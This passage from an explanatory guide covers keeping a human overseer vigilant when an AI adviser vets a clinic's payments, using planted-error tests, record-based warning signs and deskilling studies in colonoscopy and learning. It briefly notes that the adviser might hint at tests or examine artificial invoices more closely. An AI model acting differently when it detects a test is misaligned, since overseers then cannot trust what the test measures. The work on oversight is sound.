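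The adviser mustn't reveal which errors are planted. If it says "this may be a test", or hints at it with an unusually detailed warning, she will look better at finding faults than she is. The safest design is not to tell the adviser which payments are planted, so that it treats them like any others. If she asks whether a payment is a test, it can truthfully answer that it doesn't know. The adviser might still recognise artificial invoices and examine them more carefully. The clinic can check for this by comparing how often the adviser flags planted faults with how often it flags similar real ones.

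The clinic should record separately how she does on planted errors that the adviser flags and on those it misses. The first result shows whether she acts on warnings, and the second shows whether she can find an error without one. Even if she does well on both, the test covers only the kinds of error that the accountant thought to plant.

### Warning signs in ordinary records

The clinic can also look for signs of trouble in records it already keeps. Each sign below can have a harmless explanation, so none of them proves that the office manager has stopped checking.

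| Change in the records | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | She approves after a quick look | She has become faster with practice |
| She hardly ever overrules the adviser | She defers to it | The adviser has improved |
| She opens fewer documents | She trusts the adviser's summary | The adviser quotes the relevant lines |
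| Her written reasons repeat the same words | She fills in the form without thinking | The payments are nearly identical |
| Large and small payments take her equally long | She has stopped adjusting her effort to the risk | The large payments are routine, such as rent |
| The accountant finds more faults in approved payments | She misses more | The agent makes more mistakes |

Suppose her average review falls from 90 seconds to 30 while she continues to approve 97% of payments. She may have become more skilled or less careful, and payments per hour would rise either way. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) warns against measuring speed and productivity while ignoring a gradual loss of vigilance. Planted errors can help distinguish skill from carelessness. If she caught 14 of 20 planted errors before her reviews got shorter and catches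 14 of 20 similar ones afterwards, the shorter reviews are probably fine. If she now catches only 5, the clinic should reduce the number of payments she reviews or change what the adviser shows her.

### Doctors' unaided detection after using AI

An overseer may miss faults because she relies on the adviser, or because she has become worse at finding them herself. The clinic can detect this loss of skill only by testing her without the adviser.

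The most direct evidence from working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to mark suspicious growths, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

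Before doctors had access to the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had access, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall, because the periods before and after may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended a screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting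 the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and suspects that differences between the patients remained after the statistical adjustments.

In the study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived. In the months after it arrived, they found them in 25.3% of patients with the AI switched on and 22.4% without it. If using AI had weakened the doctors' unaided work, comparing only the two later figures would exaggerate the AI's benefit. Before installing the adviser, the clinic should therefore measure how many faults the office manager catches alone.

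A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
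|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group had detectably gained or lost skill. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone.

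That explanation is possible, but the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%. By the formula above, detecting that change takes about 1,376 examinations per phase, and 688 would give only about a 50% chance. The less experienced doctors performed only 476 examinations in the last phase, and they may have improved through practice, which could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

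Direct evidence from other medical work is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study.

### Learning with AI help

An adviser might also stop the office manager from learning a skill in the first place. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI help affects later unaided work in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then on three more after it was removed without warning. They solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for people who had never had AI.

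Part of that gap probably came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with poor maths skills could pass this test by copying the AI. The second experiment screened people with a test they took without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, though a gap this large would still be unlikely by chance alone (*p* = 0.019).

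How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. The experiment also lasted only about 15 minutes, and participants earned no extra money for correct answers.

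Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper. Those who asked for it did worse after it was removed, and predictions based on their scores with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more, but this association may not be causal, because people who find puzzles hard may also ask for more help. At the clinic, the office manager's record with the adviser therefore can't show how well she would do without it.

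AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two experiments with opposite results. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. Among those with the assistant, people who used it to explain concepts gained most, while people who used it to generate text lost their gains when it was removed, though here too people chose how to use it.

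A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, with about 1,000 students, comes closer to testing the form of help itself. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that unrestricted GPT-4 improved students' practice scores by 48%, but that these students scored 17% lower than others in an exam without it. A version that guided students with a scaffold largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). The same paper cautions that such experiments don't establish a lasting loss of skill. They mostly measure performance soon after the help ends, and solving fractions is a different task from checking an AI's work.

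### Direct answers and later errors

Spatola's research is closer to the overseer's task because it examines what happens when an AI that people have come to rely on makes a mistake. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared three kinds of chatbot help: instructions only, answers only, and both together. Spatola (2026) reports that people relied more over time on help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers. This reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance.

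The article describes the link between direct answers and growing reliance as an association and doesn't give the size of either effect. It also doesn't show that people lost the skill of detecting errors. They may have kept the skill but stopped looking, in which case they would do well in a test without AI and badly in one with it. The office manager in the 200-payment example shows this pattern on the faults that the adviser misses.

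Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. A test in the adviser's first week can't detect reliance that takes months to develop, so the clinic should repeat the test every few months. Repeated tests can also detect changes in people's own ability, which changed among the practised raters in the Google DeepMind study.

### What unaided practice can and cannot restore

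The clinic could have the office manager check ten payments a month without the adviser, and have the accountant tell her within a few days what she missed. At five minutes per payment, she would spend about ten hours a year on this, plus the accountant's time. Some of the payments should contain planted errors, because if all ten were sound she would learn only to approve them.

This practice could keep her in the habit of opening the delivery notes and the visitors' log, and it could restore checks she once did well but has neglected. It would also show the clinic what she can currently do alone. She needs the accountant's feedback, because without it she could repeat the same mistake every month and grow more confident in it.

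None of these studies tested regular unaided practice as a remedy, and the Polish study is a reason for caution about relying on it. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still performed 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, and their detection rate in those examinations was lower than before. If the AI caused the fall, doing almost half the work unaided was not enough to prevent it.

Practice also can't give the office manager knowledge she never had. Checking ten payments a month won't teach her how to record a leased scanner in the accounts, although an accounting course might. Practising without the adviser may not stop her from deferring to it when it is switched back on. For that, she needs to practise with the adviser on, using planted errors that it misses, and find out afterwards which of its wrong verdicts she accepted.
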